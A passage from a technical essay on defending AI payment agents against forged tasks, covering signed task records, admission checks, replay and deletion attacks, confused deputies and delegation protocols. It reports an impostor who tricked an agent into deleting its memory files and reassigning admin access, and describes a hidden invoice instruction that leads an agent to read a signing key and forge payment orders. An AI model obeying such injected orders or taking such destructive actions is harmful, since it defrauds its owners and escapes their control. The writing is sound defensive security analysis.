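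Another researcher did claim to be Ash's owner, changing a Discord display name to the owner's name, "Chris", and repeating some requests that Ash had already refused. Ash checked the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, and refused again. The researcher then used the same false name to open a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the impostor as its owner. Ash deleted the files that stored its memory and configuration, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

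Discord supplied a reliable identifier, so this attack was preventable. But the system left it to the model to check the identifier, and in the new channel the model relied on the display name and tone instead. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to the agent's instructions. That would help, but the model would still have to compare the IDs. The harness could do the comparison itself and block privileged requests from anyone but the owner, regardless of how the model identified the sender.

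The study also includes successful refusals. Two agents, Doug and Mira, received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both rejected it, and Doug objected to the sender's offers of proof because "I'm letting you define what counts as proof." They then asked for confirmation through the Discord account and got it. The agents reached the right conclusion, but their check could not have detected a takeover, because an impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer.

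Shapira and colleagues conclude that instructions and data are "fundamentally indistinguishable" to a language model. This is slightly overstated, since Leong's probes could detect the markers between them. Their narrower point is better supported. The model cannot verify that the person writing is the agent's owner, even if the agent's instructions say who its owner is.

### Models that refused every attack

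The strongest counterargument is that some models resisted the forgeries. In Leong's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 never obeyed a forged order. A program that revised its attacks when they failed needed at most 50 attempts to defeat the strongest single prompt defence on GPT-4.1-mini, but made no progress against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused more than 14 variations on fake system tags and role-play. A company should choose such a model if it can, because attacking it will take more work.

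A score of zero is harder to interpret. Leong also tested 37 models on prepared conversations, including one in which an attacker had inserted an entry among the legitimate tasks in a queue. Across the four types of attack, the models obeyed in 45.2% of trials on average, and the eight Claude models in none. But for Claude Opus 5, the provider's content filter had stopped 238 of the 250 queue trials before the model could answer. Leong also ran no matching test with legitimate requests, so the other zeros could reflect good judgement or a general reluctance to use the tool. Reluctance is a real possibility, because in another of Leong's tests, Gemini 3 Flash Preview obeyed no attacks but, under one arrangement of the conversation, also carried out none of 50 authorised deletions.

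Even a genuine result of zero successes in 150 trials is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.5%. At that rate, a thief who could queue 100 records would have a 92% chance that at least one worked, if the attempts were independent. The calculation also assumes that the thief uses the tested wording, but real attackers look for wording that was not tested. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them thought of opening a new channel. In one of Leong's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four reworded attacks but followed the fourth, which listed the order to delete third among mundane tasks, in 69.3% of trials.

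Leong's survey of models ended in August 2026, and later models may well refuse more of these attacks. Refusals help when the instruction itself is strange, such as one to pay a supplier nobody has heard of, but they don't protect against a forged task that reads exactly like T-1042.

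## Signing tasks and checking them before the agent reads them

When Ana queues task T-1042, her software attaches a tag, a short value calculated from the task record and a secret key. An attacker could copy the task's wording exactly but could not compute the tag without the key. The record must pass an admission check before the model sees it. Ordinary software verifies the tag in this check, and the model plays no part in the decision.

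### What the tag has to cover

A tag on Ana's sentence alone would show that a key holder wrote it. It would also stay valid if someone submitted the same sentence tomorrow or sent it to another agent. Ana's software therefore fills in a longer record and computes the tag over all of it:

| Field | Value in T-1042 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The sentence Ana typed | The instruction the model will read |
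| Author | Ana | Must match the owner of the key |
| Agent | The payment agent | Prevents use at another agent |
| Target | Invoice 88, supplier A | Names the object in a form that software can compare |
| Limit | 1,200 euros | Caps the payment |
| Issued | Today, 14:00 | Exposes records dated in the future |
| Expires | Today, 18:00 | Exposes late deliveries |
| One-time number | 128 random bits | Exposes second deliveries |

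The tag protects only what the record contains. If the agent looks up supplier A's bank account in its notes, a planted note can still divert the payment. Ana's software could prevent this by adding the account number to the target, provided other software later checks the actual payment against it. Ana's software could also add a hash of the invoice file, a short value that changes if anyone edits the file.

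The software then turns the fields into one fixed sequence of bytes. Changing a single byte changes the whole tag, and two programs can easily write the same record differently, for example by reordering the fields or writing 1200 as 1200.00. A genuine tag would then fail verification. The simplest fix is to store and verify the exact bytes that Ana's software signed, rather than rebuild them from database columns.

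The format also has to mark where each field ends. Suppose a program joins the invoice number 88 directly to the amount 1200, giving "881200". Invoice 8 for 81,200 euros gives the same bytes and therefore the same tag, so a thief could change the first invoice into the second without knowing the key. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes a scheme for signing prompts. Its formula joins the text, identifier, parent and policy without separators. This is probably mathematical shorthand, but a programmer who copied it literally could create the same flaw.

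### The admission check, step by step

In the pseudocode below, `queue_task` runs on Ana's side and `admit` runs before the harness passes anything to the model.

```
queue_task(record, key):
    data = encode(record)
    tag  = make_tag(key, data)
    store data, key.id, tag

admit(data, key_id, tag):
    key = trusted_keys[key_id]
    if key is missing or revoked:           reject
    if tag does not match key and data:     reject
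    record = decode(data)
    if record.author is not key.owner:      reject
    if record.agent is not this agent:      reject
    if now is before record.issued:         reject
    if now is at or after record.expires:   reject
    if not claim_once(record.number):       reject
    pass record to the harness
```

The function `claim_once` adds the one-time number to a list that all workers share, and fails if the number is already there. It has to check the list and add the number in one indivisible step, because otherwise two workers could check at the same moment, both find the number unused, and both pay. Any error, such as a key store that doesn't respond, counts as a rejection.

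The check tests the tag before decoding because decoders are complicated programs, and a thief could craft bytes that exploit a bug in one. It marks the one-time number as used only after every other test passes. Otherwise, a thief who had seen T-1042's number could send junk containing it, and the check would reject the real task as a repeat.

Here is what happens to five deliveries:

| Delivery | Test that fails | Result |
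|---|---|---|
| T-1042 as Ana queued it, at 15:00 | None | The model receives the task |
| T-1042 with the amount changed to 12,000 euros, at 15:00 | Tag | Rejected |
| The original T-1042 a second time, at 15:10 | One-time number | Rejected |
| The original T-1042 for the first time, at 18:05 | Expiry | Rejected |
| The original T-1042 sent to the company's refund agent, at 15:00 | Agent | Rejected |

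The tag is valid in the last three rows, so a check that tested only the tag would let all three through.

The harness must then use the same copy of the record that it checked. If it reads the text from the database again, someone could change the entry between the check and the second read. Leong built a prototype that puts a similar check in front of an agent's memory, and says its tests did not cover such timing attacks.

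Expiry also depends on clocks. NHI Management Group's *How do signatures and timestamp validation work together for agent governance?* warns that clock drift and delayed queues can make freshness checks unreliable. A company that tolerates a clock difference of, say, two minutes must keep each used number until two minutes after the record expires, or the record can run again. The same guidance recommends the shortest practical lifetime for risky actions but says no universal standard exists. A queue that holds tasks over a weekend can't use lifetimes of a few minutes, so it relies more on the list of used numbers.

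### Repeats without an attacker

Messages can also be delivered twice by accident. According to the documentation for Kombu, a Python messaging library, retrying after an ambiguous failure can publish duplicate messages. Kombu also lets a worker request redelivery of messages it has not confirmed, and the server may then send them to a different worker. That worker would not recognize the repeat if the list of used numbers were kept only in the first worker's memory. Leong's prototype rejected all 452 immediate attempts to reuse a single-use permission token, but it ran in one process, so the result is weak evidence about a queue with several workers.

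Ana's software also has to avoid creating duplicates. If her connection drops while she is queueing T-1042, the software should resend the same record. If it creates a new one with a new number, both records are genuine and the agent pays twice.

If a worker claims the number and then crashes before paying, the check rejects the redelivered task and supplier A gets nothing. Paying before claiming the number would bring back the risk of a double payment. No order of the steps avoids both failures, because the queue and the bank are separate systems. If the bank refuses to process the same payment reference twice, a common remedy is to send it the one-time number as the reference. The worker can then safely retry a task that the list shows as claimed but unfinished.

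### One shared key or a key pair

A message authentication code, or MAC, uses the same secret key to make a tag and to check it. A common choice, HMAC-SHA256, applies a hash function twice:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here m is the record's bytes, K is the key padded to 64 bytes, and H is the hash function SHA-256. The symbol ‖ joins two byte sequences, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and ipad and opad are fixed constants. With the simpler H(K ‖ m), someone who knew T-1042's tag and the length of K ‖ m could compute a valid tag for the same record with extra text added at the end, without knowing the key. HMAC's outer hash prevents this. The tags have 256 bits, so guessing one is infeasible.

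The admission check uses the key to recompute the tag and then compares the two values, so any program that can check T-1042 can also forge it. For example, celers_protocol's *auth.rs*, part of a library that signs messages for the Celery task queue, has a usage example in which one object, built from one secret, both signs and verifies a message. Leong calls the prototype's HMAC tags "signatures" for short, but explains in a footnote that outsiders can't verify them and that they don't prove which key holder wrote a record.

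A digital signature uses two keys. Ana's software signs each record with a private key, and the server checks it with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. A thief who copies everything on the server therefore still can't sign records as Ana. But a thief who can change the server's list of trusted keys can add their own public key under Ana's name, and the server will then accept their records as hers. The list needs protection against changes, but it doesn't have to be secret.

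The difference also matters if Ana denies having ordered a payment. If the key is shared, either she or an administrator of the checking server could have written the record, and the tag doesn't show which. A signature must have been made with her private key, though malware on her laptop could have made it.

A MAC is adequate when one program writes all the tasks and an equally trusted program checks them. Signatures are better for a company with several operators. If the company uses MACs anyway, it should at least give each operator a separate key, so that one operator cannot forge another's tasks.

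### An agent that can read the key can write its own orders

Suppose the payment agent's harness keeps a shared MAC key in a file, and the agent can run commands. Invoice 88 contains a hidden instruction to open the file, compute a tag for a payment of 5,000 euros to supplier B, and add the record to the queue in Ana's name. If the model complies, the record passes every test. If the model also sends the key to the attacker, that one successful prompt injection allows forged orders to keep arriving long after someone has deleted the invoice.

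Ana's private key should therefore be on her own device, preferably in a hardware token that signs records without revealing the key. The admission check should run under a separate system account or on another machine, where the agent's tools can't read its files or change its list of trusted keys. If the check uses a MAC, it must not give the agent access to a function for making tags, since the agent could then make valid tags without having the key. Many companies prefer to keep the keys on the dashboard's server, which signs for whoever is logged in, but then a tag proves only that the record came from a logged-in account.

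Leong's prototype creates temporary keys in memory and has no way to replace or revoke them. This is fine for a demonstration, but a queue whose tasks wait for days needs keys that survive a restart, because otherwise every waiting record would fail verification after one.

In Rajagopalan and Rao's scheme, when a user starts a piece of work, the agent writes the first prompt and signs it with its own key. The signature therefore shows that the agent presented this text as the user's request, but not that the user made it. Separate enforcement software looks up the rules for the tool and the organisation, so a compromised agent could not exceed those rules, but it could invent an order from Ana that they allow. The paper states that an agent with signing keys cannot forge a parent prompt's policy, but this doesn't prevent an invented order, because the first prompt has no parent. Having Ana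 sign the first prompt herself would fix the problem.

### Message signing in Celery

Celery is a Python task queue built for ordinary background jobs rather than for language models. According to Celery's *Security* guide, its workers trust by default that nobody has tampered with the data they get from the broker, the server that stores and forwards messages. An administrator can turn on signing by selecting the "auth" format and supplying a private key, a certificate with the matching public key, and a folder of trusted certificates. The administrator should also make "auth" the only format that workers accept, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the signature check by sending an ordinary unsigned message.

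Celery signs the encoded bytes, and the worker verifies the signature before decoding them. This is the right order because, according to a comment in the code, it avoids potential flaws in the decoding step.

However, the signature seems to cover much less than T-1042 needs. In the current format, according to Celery's *Message Protocol*, the message body contains the task's arguments, and separate headers contain the name of the function to run, the task's identifier and the expiry time. Kombu, which Celery uses to send messages, applies the signing format only to the body. An intruder with write access to the broker could therefore keep Ana's signed arguments (invoice 88, supplier A, 1,200 euros) and change the header so that the worker calls a different function with them. The intruder could also remove the expiry time. Both attacks are inferences from documentation and code for several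 versions, and only a test on a running installation would confirm them. Changing the function would work only if the worker offers another one that takes the same arguments and does something useful to the intruder.

The older message format kept all the fields in the body, where a signature would have covered them. The developers moved the fields to headers so that workers and intermediate programs could read them without decoding the body, but this left them outside the signature's protection.

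The code that receives a signed message also accepts repeats, because it verifies the signature and decodes the body but keeps no list of earlier messages. It doesn't check for an intended recipient either. A company that uses Celery for agent tasks can get around these gaps by putting T-1042's whole record, including its own tag, inside the arguments and running a separate admission check in the worker.

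Celery signs tasks with key pairs, which should prevent a worker from forging them. But in Celery's official example, *mysecureapp.py*, the program that sends tasks and the worker that runs them load the same private key. An administrator who copies the example for an agent therefore lets that agent's worker sign new tasks. It is safer to give the worker its own key and keep that key's certificate out of the folder used to check tasks. But in a Celery chain, where one task follows another, each worker sends the next task itself and needs a trusted key to do so.

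### A2AS and hashes without a key

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security framework for agents that includes "authenticated prompts". Software computes an "integrity hash" from a prompt's origin, content and metadata, and puts it in the markup around the prompt. If the hash is wrong, the software can reject the prompt before the model processes it. The paper compares this to signing web requests with HMAC but doesn't mention a secret key.

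A hash computed without a key cannot authenticate T-1042. Suppose Ana's software stores the record with its SHA-256 hash. Anyone can compute SHA-256, so a thief with access to the database can change 1,200 euros to 12,000 and replace the old hash with the hash of the altered record. The check will then find a match. The thief could just as easily write a new record in Ana's name and hash that.

A plain hash does detect accidental damage and edits by someone who can change the record but not the hash. If Ana's software kept the hash in a separate, protected place, a match would show that the record had not changed since the hash was stored. But the protection would come from the storage, and the hash would have to be long enough. The paper's example, "7c3d0c6d", has eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits, which allows only about 4.3 billion values. A thief with an ordinary computer could vary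 the spacing in a malicious record until its hash matched that of T-1042, and this would take minutes. The printed value may be an abbreviation, but the paper doesn't indicate this.

Adding a secret key would fix most of this. The thief could no longer test guesses privately, and the check could block a sender after a few failures. The comparison with HMAC suggests that Neelou and colleagues may have had a key in mind, and nothing in the framework prevents a developer from adding one. But "authenticated" is too strong a word for the published version, which does not establish who wrote a prompt. The paper lists binding prompts to identities only as a possible extension.

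In one of the paper's examples, which is close to Ana's situation, an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice so that an agent replaces the supplier's bank account. The hash only provides a history for later investigation. Even a keyed tag would be valid here, because the malicious line was in the invoice before the software computed the tag.

### Missing, late and reordered tasks

Suppose Ana realises at 14:20 that invoice 88 is a duplicate and queues T-1043, "cancel T-1042". A thief who wants the payment to go ahead deletes T-1043 from the database. T-1042 still passes every test, and the agent pays. Holding T-1043 back until 15:00 would have the same effect. The thief needs no key for either, because each tag covers only one record. Leong acknowledges that tags on individual records cannot detect silent deletion. Kombu even has a single command that deletes every waiting message, with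 a warning that there is no undo.

Sequence numbers are a partial remedy. Ana's software numbers her records in order and includes the number in the signed bytes, so that T-1042 might be her record 417 and T-1043 her record 418. The admission check remembers the last number it accepted from her and takes only the next one. If 419 arrives after 417, the check holds it back and reports a gap. Rajagopalan and Rao use a strict version of this idea, in which a request must carry the current number of the agent's stored context or the enforcement software rejects it. (They credit their third theorem with preventing repeats, but that theorem only limits how many prompts can descend from one another. The comparison of numbers does the work.)

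Strict numbering detects reordering, and it detects a deletion once a later record arrives, but it can't detect the deletion of Ana's newest record. If T-1043, numbered 418, is the last task she queues that day and someone deletes it, the sequence ends at 417 with no visible gap. Strict numbering also makes the queue easier to block, because one lost record stops everything Ana queues afterwards until someone resolves the gap.

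A signed queue summary closes most of the remaining gap. At regular intervals, perhaps every five minutes, a trusted program signs a statement containing the time, Ana's latest sequence number and a hash of the list of her open tasks. The check holds each payment until it has compared the queue with a recent summary. If a summary from 14:25 gives 418 as Ana's latest number, the check can detect that the cancellation is missing. The time in the summary prevents the thief from passing off an old one as current, and the check has to stop payments if no new summary arrives. A cancellation that Ana sends after the latest summary can still disappear unnoticed, so a shorter interval gives better protection but takes more work.

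If the database server signs a summary of its contents, it will sign the queue even when T-1043 is already missing. Each record's author therefore has to notify the signer about the record before it reaches storage.

For a long queue, the summary can use a Merkle tree. Software hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value remains, and the trusted program signs that value. A worker can then use about 20 hashes to confirm that T-1042 belongs to a queue of a million records, instead of reading the whole queue. Leong mentions Merkle trees as the remedy for deletion but did not build one.

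Neither method guarantees that a task will be delivered. A thief who controls storage can hold T-1042 until it expires at 18:00, and the check will then correctly refuse it. The supplier goes unpaid, but the company can find out why.

### Two programs that read the same bytes differently

A valid tag guarantees that the bytes are unchanged, but programs can still interpret them differently. JSON, a common text format for records, doesn't reliably prevent a field from appearing twice. When a field is repeated, some programs use the first value and others use the last.

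Suppose Ana's form copies the supplier's invoice reference into the record without escaping special characters. A dishonest supplier puts `", "amount": 12000, "x": "` in the reference. Ana's software then signs a record with two amounts, 1,200 and 12,000. If the program that checks limits uses the first and the payment program uses the last, the check approves 1,200 euros and the bank sends 12,000. The tag is genuine because Ana's own software produced it. The remedy is to reject records with repeated fields, decode each record once, and pass the decoded values to every later step instead of the original text. Leong's evaluation did not test this kind of attack either.

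Celery's code contains a less dangerous mismatch, which can make a worker reject a genuine task rather than accept a forged one. Celery joins the parts of a signed message with a two-byte separator and later splits the message wherever those bytes occur. If they also occur inside the task's body, the worker reads only the first part of the body and the signature check fails. JSON text cannot contain those bytes, but some binary formats can.

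### When someone steals the key

The admission check cannot detect a forgery made with a stolen key, because the forged record has a valid tag. The best-documented example of such a forgery involved logins rather than tasks. In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with China, got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. The intrusion affected more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The official account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

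The group had stolen a key that Microsoft used to sign authentication tokens, small records that identify a logged-in user to a mail server, so the attackers could sign their own tokens. The key dated from 2016 and was meant for consumer accounts, so it should not have worked for government mail. But a flaw in Microsoft's validation software let tokens signed with a consumer key work for organisations' accounts too. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the Board as saying that the key and the flaw together gave "full access to essentially any Exchange Online account".

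A task queue can have the same flaw. If the admission check accepts any trusted key for any author, someone who steals the most junior operator's key can write orders as the finance director, so the pseudocode compares the author with the key's owner. Microsoft's key also still worked seven years after the company created it. Replacing keys on a schedule and removing the old ones from the trusted list limits how long a stolen key stays useful.

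Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key when the Board published its report, according to Help Net Security. The Board found that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", according to the extract in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). A company with one payment agent has fewer keys to protect but is less likely than Microsoft to notice that one has been stolen. It should assume that a theft could go undetected for a while and limit what each key can do. A thief with Ana's key can't order a payment of more than 5,000 euros, but could queue a hundred payments of that size unless the company also caps her daily total.

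Suppose Ana does notice, and reports at 15:00 that someone has stolen the device with her key. The company revokes the key at once. From then on, the check rejects everything signed with it, including the real T-1042, which is still waiting. Accepting records with earlier issue times would be risky, because the thief can write "issued 14:00" in a record created at 15:30. The company can make an exception if a signed queue summary from before the theft lists T-1042, since the thief could not have added it to that summary afterwards. Without such a summary, Ana has to queue the payment again with a new key.

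## Why a valid signature is not permission

An attacker doesn't need Ana's key if a trusted program will sign what the attacker writes. The record then has a valid tag and an accurate author field, but nobody with the right to order the payment has ordered it. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

### A compiler that overwrote the billing file

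The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The compiler also wrote debugging output to whatever file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

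The obvious fixes don't work. Blocking output to other directories would stop users who had good reasons to send it there, and some users might have legitimate access to the system directory. A list of forbidden files would need an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission.

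Hardy attributes the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own permission, with no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are unforgeable objects that each identify a file and grant permission to write to it. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

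### A stranger's order with a genuine signature

Suppose Ana's company runs a mail service that turns messages sent to its invoice address into task records for the payment agent and signs each record with its own key. A stranger emails "pay invoice 91 to supplier B, 4,800 euros", and the service copies the sentence into a record and signs it. The record passes the admission check because the mail service is its author. The stranger chose the payment but relied on the service's authority, just as the Tymshare user chose the file but relied on the compiler's permission.

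The service's signature could mean that this email arrived, that someone has checked the invoice, or that the service orders the payment. The company should specify in the record which one applies, and should authorise the mail service only to queue invoices for review. If Ana then approves invoice 91, her own signed order authorises the payment.

A valid signature identifies who vouched for a record, but it doesn't show that the signer had the right to order the action or meant to. Ana's signature would be valid on a 6,000-euro order even if that exceeded her limit. It would also be valid if malware showed her invoice 88 but submitted a different record for signing. A better record of her authority would help catch the order above her limit, but not the substituted record.

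### Handing on 1,200 euros

A delegation chain records the steps by which authority passes from a person to an agent and on to further agents. Suppose Ana asks a planning agent to deal with invoice 88, and the planning agent passes the payment to a separate payment agent. The chain then consists of the company's rule for Ana and two signed grants:

| Giver | Receiver | May pay | Limit | Valid until |
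|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Ana | Any approved supplier | 5,000 euros | End of the year |
| Ana | Planning agent | Invoice 88, supplier A | 1,200 euros | Today, 18:00 |
| Planning agent | Payment agent | Invoice 88, supplier A | 1,200 euros | Today, 17:30 |

Each step may keep or narrow the authority it received, but never widen it. If P₀ is the set of payments Ana may order, and P₁ and P₂ are the sets allowed by the two grants, then P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀. A verifier can test this by going through the grants in order:

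```
verify_chain(company_rule, grants, task):
    holder    = company_rule.receiver
    authority = company_rule
    for grant in grants:
        if grant.giver is not holder:                  reject
        if signature does not match holder's key:      reject
        if grant.previous is not hash(authority):      reject
        if grant.limit is above authority.limit:       reject
        if grant.targets exceed authority.targets:     reject
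        if grant.expires is after authority.expires:   reject
        holder    = grant.receiver
        authority = grant
    if task.agent is not holder:                       reject
    if task exceeds authority:                         reject
    accept
```

Ana's grant passes because 1,200 euros is below her limit of 5,000. If the planning agent then tries to grant 1,201 euros, the verifier rejects it for exceeding 1,200, even though the planning agent's signature is valid. The verifier must compare each grant with the one immediately before it, because a comparison with Ana's own limit would allow the planning agent to grant as much as 4,999. The hash of the previous grant prevents the planning agent from attaching its new grant to a more generous one that Ana made for another job.

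Narrowing permissions at each delegation doesn't limit total spending. The planning agent could authorize two payment agents to spend the same 1,200 euros, and both delegation chains would pass verification. A component with access to both payments has to keep the running total.

### Who signs each step

The most established way to pass authority between programs is an extension of OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines how a program trades one token for another at an authorization server. The planning agent could send the server one token representing Ana and another representing the payment agent. The server could then issue a token with Ana as the subject and the payment agent as the current actor. It could also issue a token that identifies only Ana, which the standard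 calls impersonation, and the recipient couldn't tell that an agent was involved. In either case the recipient relies on the server to issue tokens correctly, so someone who controls the server can create authority for anyone.

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (*HDP*; Dalugoda, 2026) instead keeps the whole delegation history in one token. An issuer signs a statement of who authorised the work, for what purpose and in which session. Each agent that passes the work on adds a signed entry with its identity, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. Each entry's signature also covers the original signature and all earlier entries, so changing an earlier entry invalidates the later signatures.

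In version 0.1, however, the issuer's key also signs the agents' entries. Dalugoda acknowledges that an entry therefore shows that the issuer recorded a step, but not which agent took it. If a company gives its agents the issuer's key, any of them can invent an authorisation from Ana. If it doesn't, each agent must ask the issuer to sign its step, which undermines the protocol's aim of working without a network.

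The chaining also fails to protect the last entry from removal, because no later signature covers it. Dalugoda claims that removing any entry breaks verification, but an agent that receives a chain of three entries can delete the third, and the remaining two still verify. The agent could do this to hide who gave it the work or to stay under the limit on the chain's length.

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) gives the signing key to the user. The draft uses "operator" for the organisation that builds and deploys the agent, so Ana would be the "user". Her receipt contains the permitted actions, explicit prohibitions, a time window and a hash of the agent's instructions. If the organisation changes the instructions after she signs, the hash no longer matches and the verifier blocks the action. This would have addressed the weakness at Lilli, where an intruder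 could apparently have rewritten the system prompts, provided that the verifier hashed the prompts the model actually received. However, correcting a typo in the instructions also invalidates every waiting receipt, and Ana has to sign again. She would also have to read the original instructions, because the hash doesn't show that they were good.

In Rajagopalan and Rao's scheme, the agent signs each prompt. Each new prompt includes the text and signature of both the prompt it came from and the original request. The payment agent's prompt would therefore still contain Ana's request to deal with invoice 88, as the first agent recorded it, no matter how many agents had reworded it since.

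### What each design does with 1,201 euros

The four designs differ most in whether they would catch the planning agent's extra euro.

For OAuth token exchange, Jones and colleagues recommend limiting a token's scope but leave the decision to the server's policy. A token can list earlier actors, but the standard forbids the recipient from using them in access decisions. The payment service therefore can't use this list to enforce the planning agent's limit, and relies on the server having refused a wider token.

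HDP doesn't test whether authority narrows as one agent delegates to another. Its entries describe what each agent did or planned to do but set no new, smaller limit, so every agent works under the scope that the human originally signed. That scope includes a free-text statement of intent and may list permitted tools. Dalugoda leaves it to other software to decide whether an action fits the scope. A new token can also refer to an older one and grant a wider scope, so a link between two HDP tokens doesn't prove that authority has narrowed.

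Nelson has the most explicit narrowing test. The verifier fetches the parent receipt, checks its signature, and confirms that the child receipt's time window fits inside the parent's. The child can allow only actions the parent permits, and it must keep all of the parent's prohibitions. It must also allow strictly less than the parent, so the planning agent could not pass on its permission to pay invoice 88 if that were its only permission. It would need another permission, such as reading the invoice, that it could leave out of the child receipt.

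The basic format describes an action by its operation and resource, with no field for an amount. To enforce the 1,200-euro limit, a developer would have to add one and extend the comparison. The pseudocode also mishandles the signature that ties a child receipt to the agent that created it. It checks this signature only if one is present, and checks it against the public key in the parent receipt. In a receipt from Ana, that key is hers. If the pseudocode is taken literally, the planning agent would need Ana's private key to delegate anything, and could then also sign new receipts in her name. The agent is probably meant to have its own key, but an implementer would have to correct the pseudocode.

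Rajagopalan and Rao narrow a request that is too wide instead of rejecting it. The child's policy allows only what the parent, the tool and the organisation all allow, keeps every prohibition from any of them, and applies the strictest constraint. A request for 1,201 euros under a limit of 1,200 is reduced to 1,200. The paper proves that permissions can never grow along a chain, but the proof assumes that every child policy was calculated this way. The printed enforcement algorithm doesn't check that assumption. It verifies the caller's signature, then combines the policy sent with the call with the tool's and the organisation's rules, without consulting the parent's policy. A compromised planning agent could therefore sign a policy allowing 1,201 euros, and the algorithm would accept it if the tool's and the organisation's rules allowed that amount. The implementation may contain a check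 that the paper omits.

### Cancelling a grant that nobody looks up

Checking a chain offline is fast, and it works when a server is down. Dalugoda estimates that verifying ten HDP entries takes less than 2 milliseconds and needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time. But an offline verifier can't learn that someone has cancelled a grant. If Ana withdraws her authorisation at 14:20, an offline check at 15:00 still accepts it. HDP has no list of cancelled tokens and relies on tokens expiring quickly, but their default lifetime is 24 hours.

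Nelson lets the user choose whether a receipt requires an online cancellation check. A verifier may normally work offline and skip the check, but if Ana marks a receipt as requiring it, an offline verifier must refuse that receipt. That seems right for payments, where a delay usually does less harm than paying the wrong invoice.

The contrast with OAuth is smaller than Dalugoda suggests. An agent must contact the authorization server each time it exchanges a token, but a recipient can often check a signed token locally with the server's public key. Cancellation is also a weakness in OAuth. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange doesn't closely tie the new token to the old one, so cancelling Ana's token doesn't necessarily cancel the one derived from it. Their example token lasts one minute, which limits the damage, but it would expire long before the start of a task that waits in the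 queue for hours. The worker would have to request the token when it starts the task.

| Design | Who signs | What the signatures cover | Offline checking | Who has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Normally the authorization server | The user, the current agent, the scope and the expiry time | Often possible, but each exchange needs the server | The authorization server |
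| HDP 0.1 | The issuer, including for agents' steps | The human's authorisation, the session and the recorded steps | Yes, but without cancellation | The issuer and anyone who holds its key |
| Delegation receipts | The user, with an agent's signature for further delegation | Permitted actions, prohibitions, times and the agent's instructions | Optional, but without cancellation | The user's device, the public log and its clock, and the verifier |
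| Authenticated prompts | The agent | The prompt, its parent, the original request and the policy | Not as described, because the verifier looks up keys and rules | The agent registry, the verifier, and the agent that records the original request |

### One standard and three proposals

OAuth token exchange is the only one of the four that has gone through a standards process. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published it as a Proposed Standard in January 2020. OAuth is widely deployed, but a company would have to check whether its own authorization server supports token exchange. Support for agents is still unsettled. McGuinness (2026) argues in an April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that the existing specifications don't provide a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types.

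HDP and delegation receipts are individual Internet-Drafts, which authors submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless someone renews them. The entry for *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) lists version 03, dated 6 October 2026, and shows no place in the IETF's publication process. *Individual Submission — draft-nelson-agent-delegation-receipts* presents Nelson's draft to an IETF mailing list as a personal proposal, and the draft expires on 15 December 2026. Both authors have published code, so a company can try the protocols, but the IETF has endorsed neither.

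Rajagopalan and Rao introduced authenticated prompts in a research paper and implemented them on the platform of Rajagopalan's company. They report that their defences detected every attack in six categories with no false alarms, but they left the full evaluation details for appendices that would appear if the paper was accepted. Readers therefore can't tell how many attacks they tried, or whether any involved an agent that lied about its own policy.

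A company that needs delegation now would do better to start with OAuth and make its server enforce the narrowing rule. It could still borrow ideas from the proposals, such as having Ana sign the original grant herself.

### Exact limits for inexact requests

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) also argue for building on OAuth in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*. They say any service dealing with an agent should be able to verify that it is an AI agent, which person it acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. In their design, the user logs in through OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth, then registers the agent and issues it a delegation token. This is a position paper, so it doesn't show how well the design works in practice.

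South and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys a flight. The user could put a credit card number in the prompt and tell the agent to stay within budget, but the limit would then hold only if the model followed the instruction. They would instead have the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit, which the user has to state as a number.

Many requests contain no numbers. Ana might write "clear supplier A's overdue invoices, but don't pay anything unusual". Software can turn "supplier A" into a supplier number and an approved bank account, and "overdue" into a list of unpaid invoices due before today. The request gives no maximum amount, so someone has to choose one. "Unusual" is harder to define, because Ana may not know what she means by it until she sees an example.

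Nelson describes how this goes wrong. Users who grant too much let the agent do things they never intended. With too few permissions, the agent stops halfway through and asks for more, and frustrated users approve ever wider permissions. The objection is strongest for open-ended work such as research or programming, where even an expert can't list the necessary actions in advance. A payment is much easier to define because it has a recipient and an amount.

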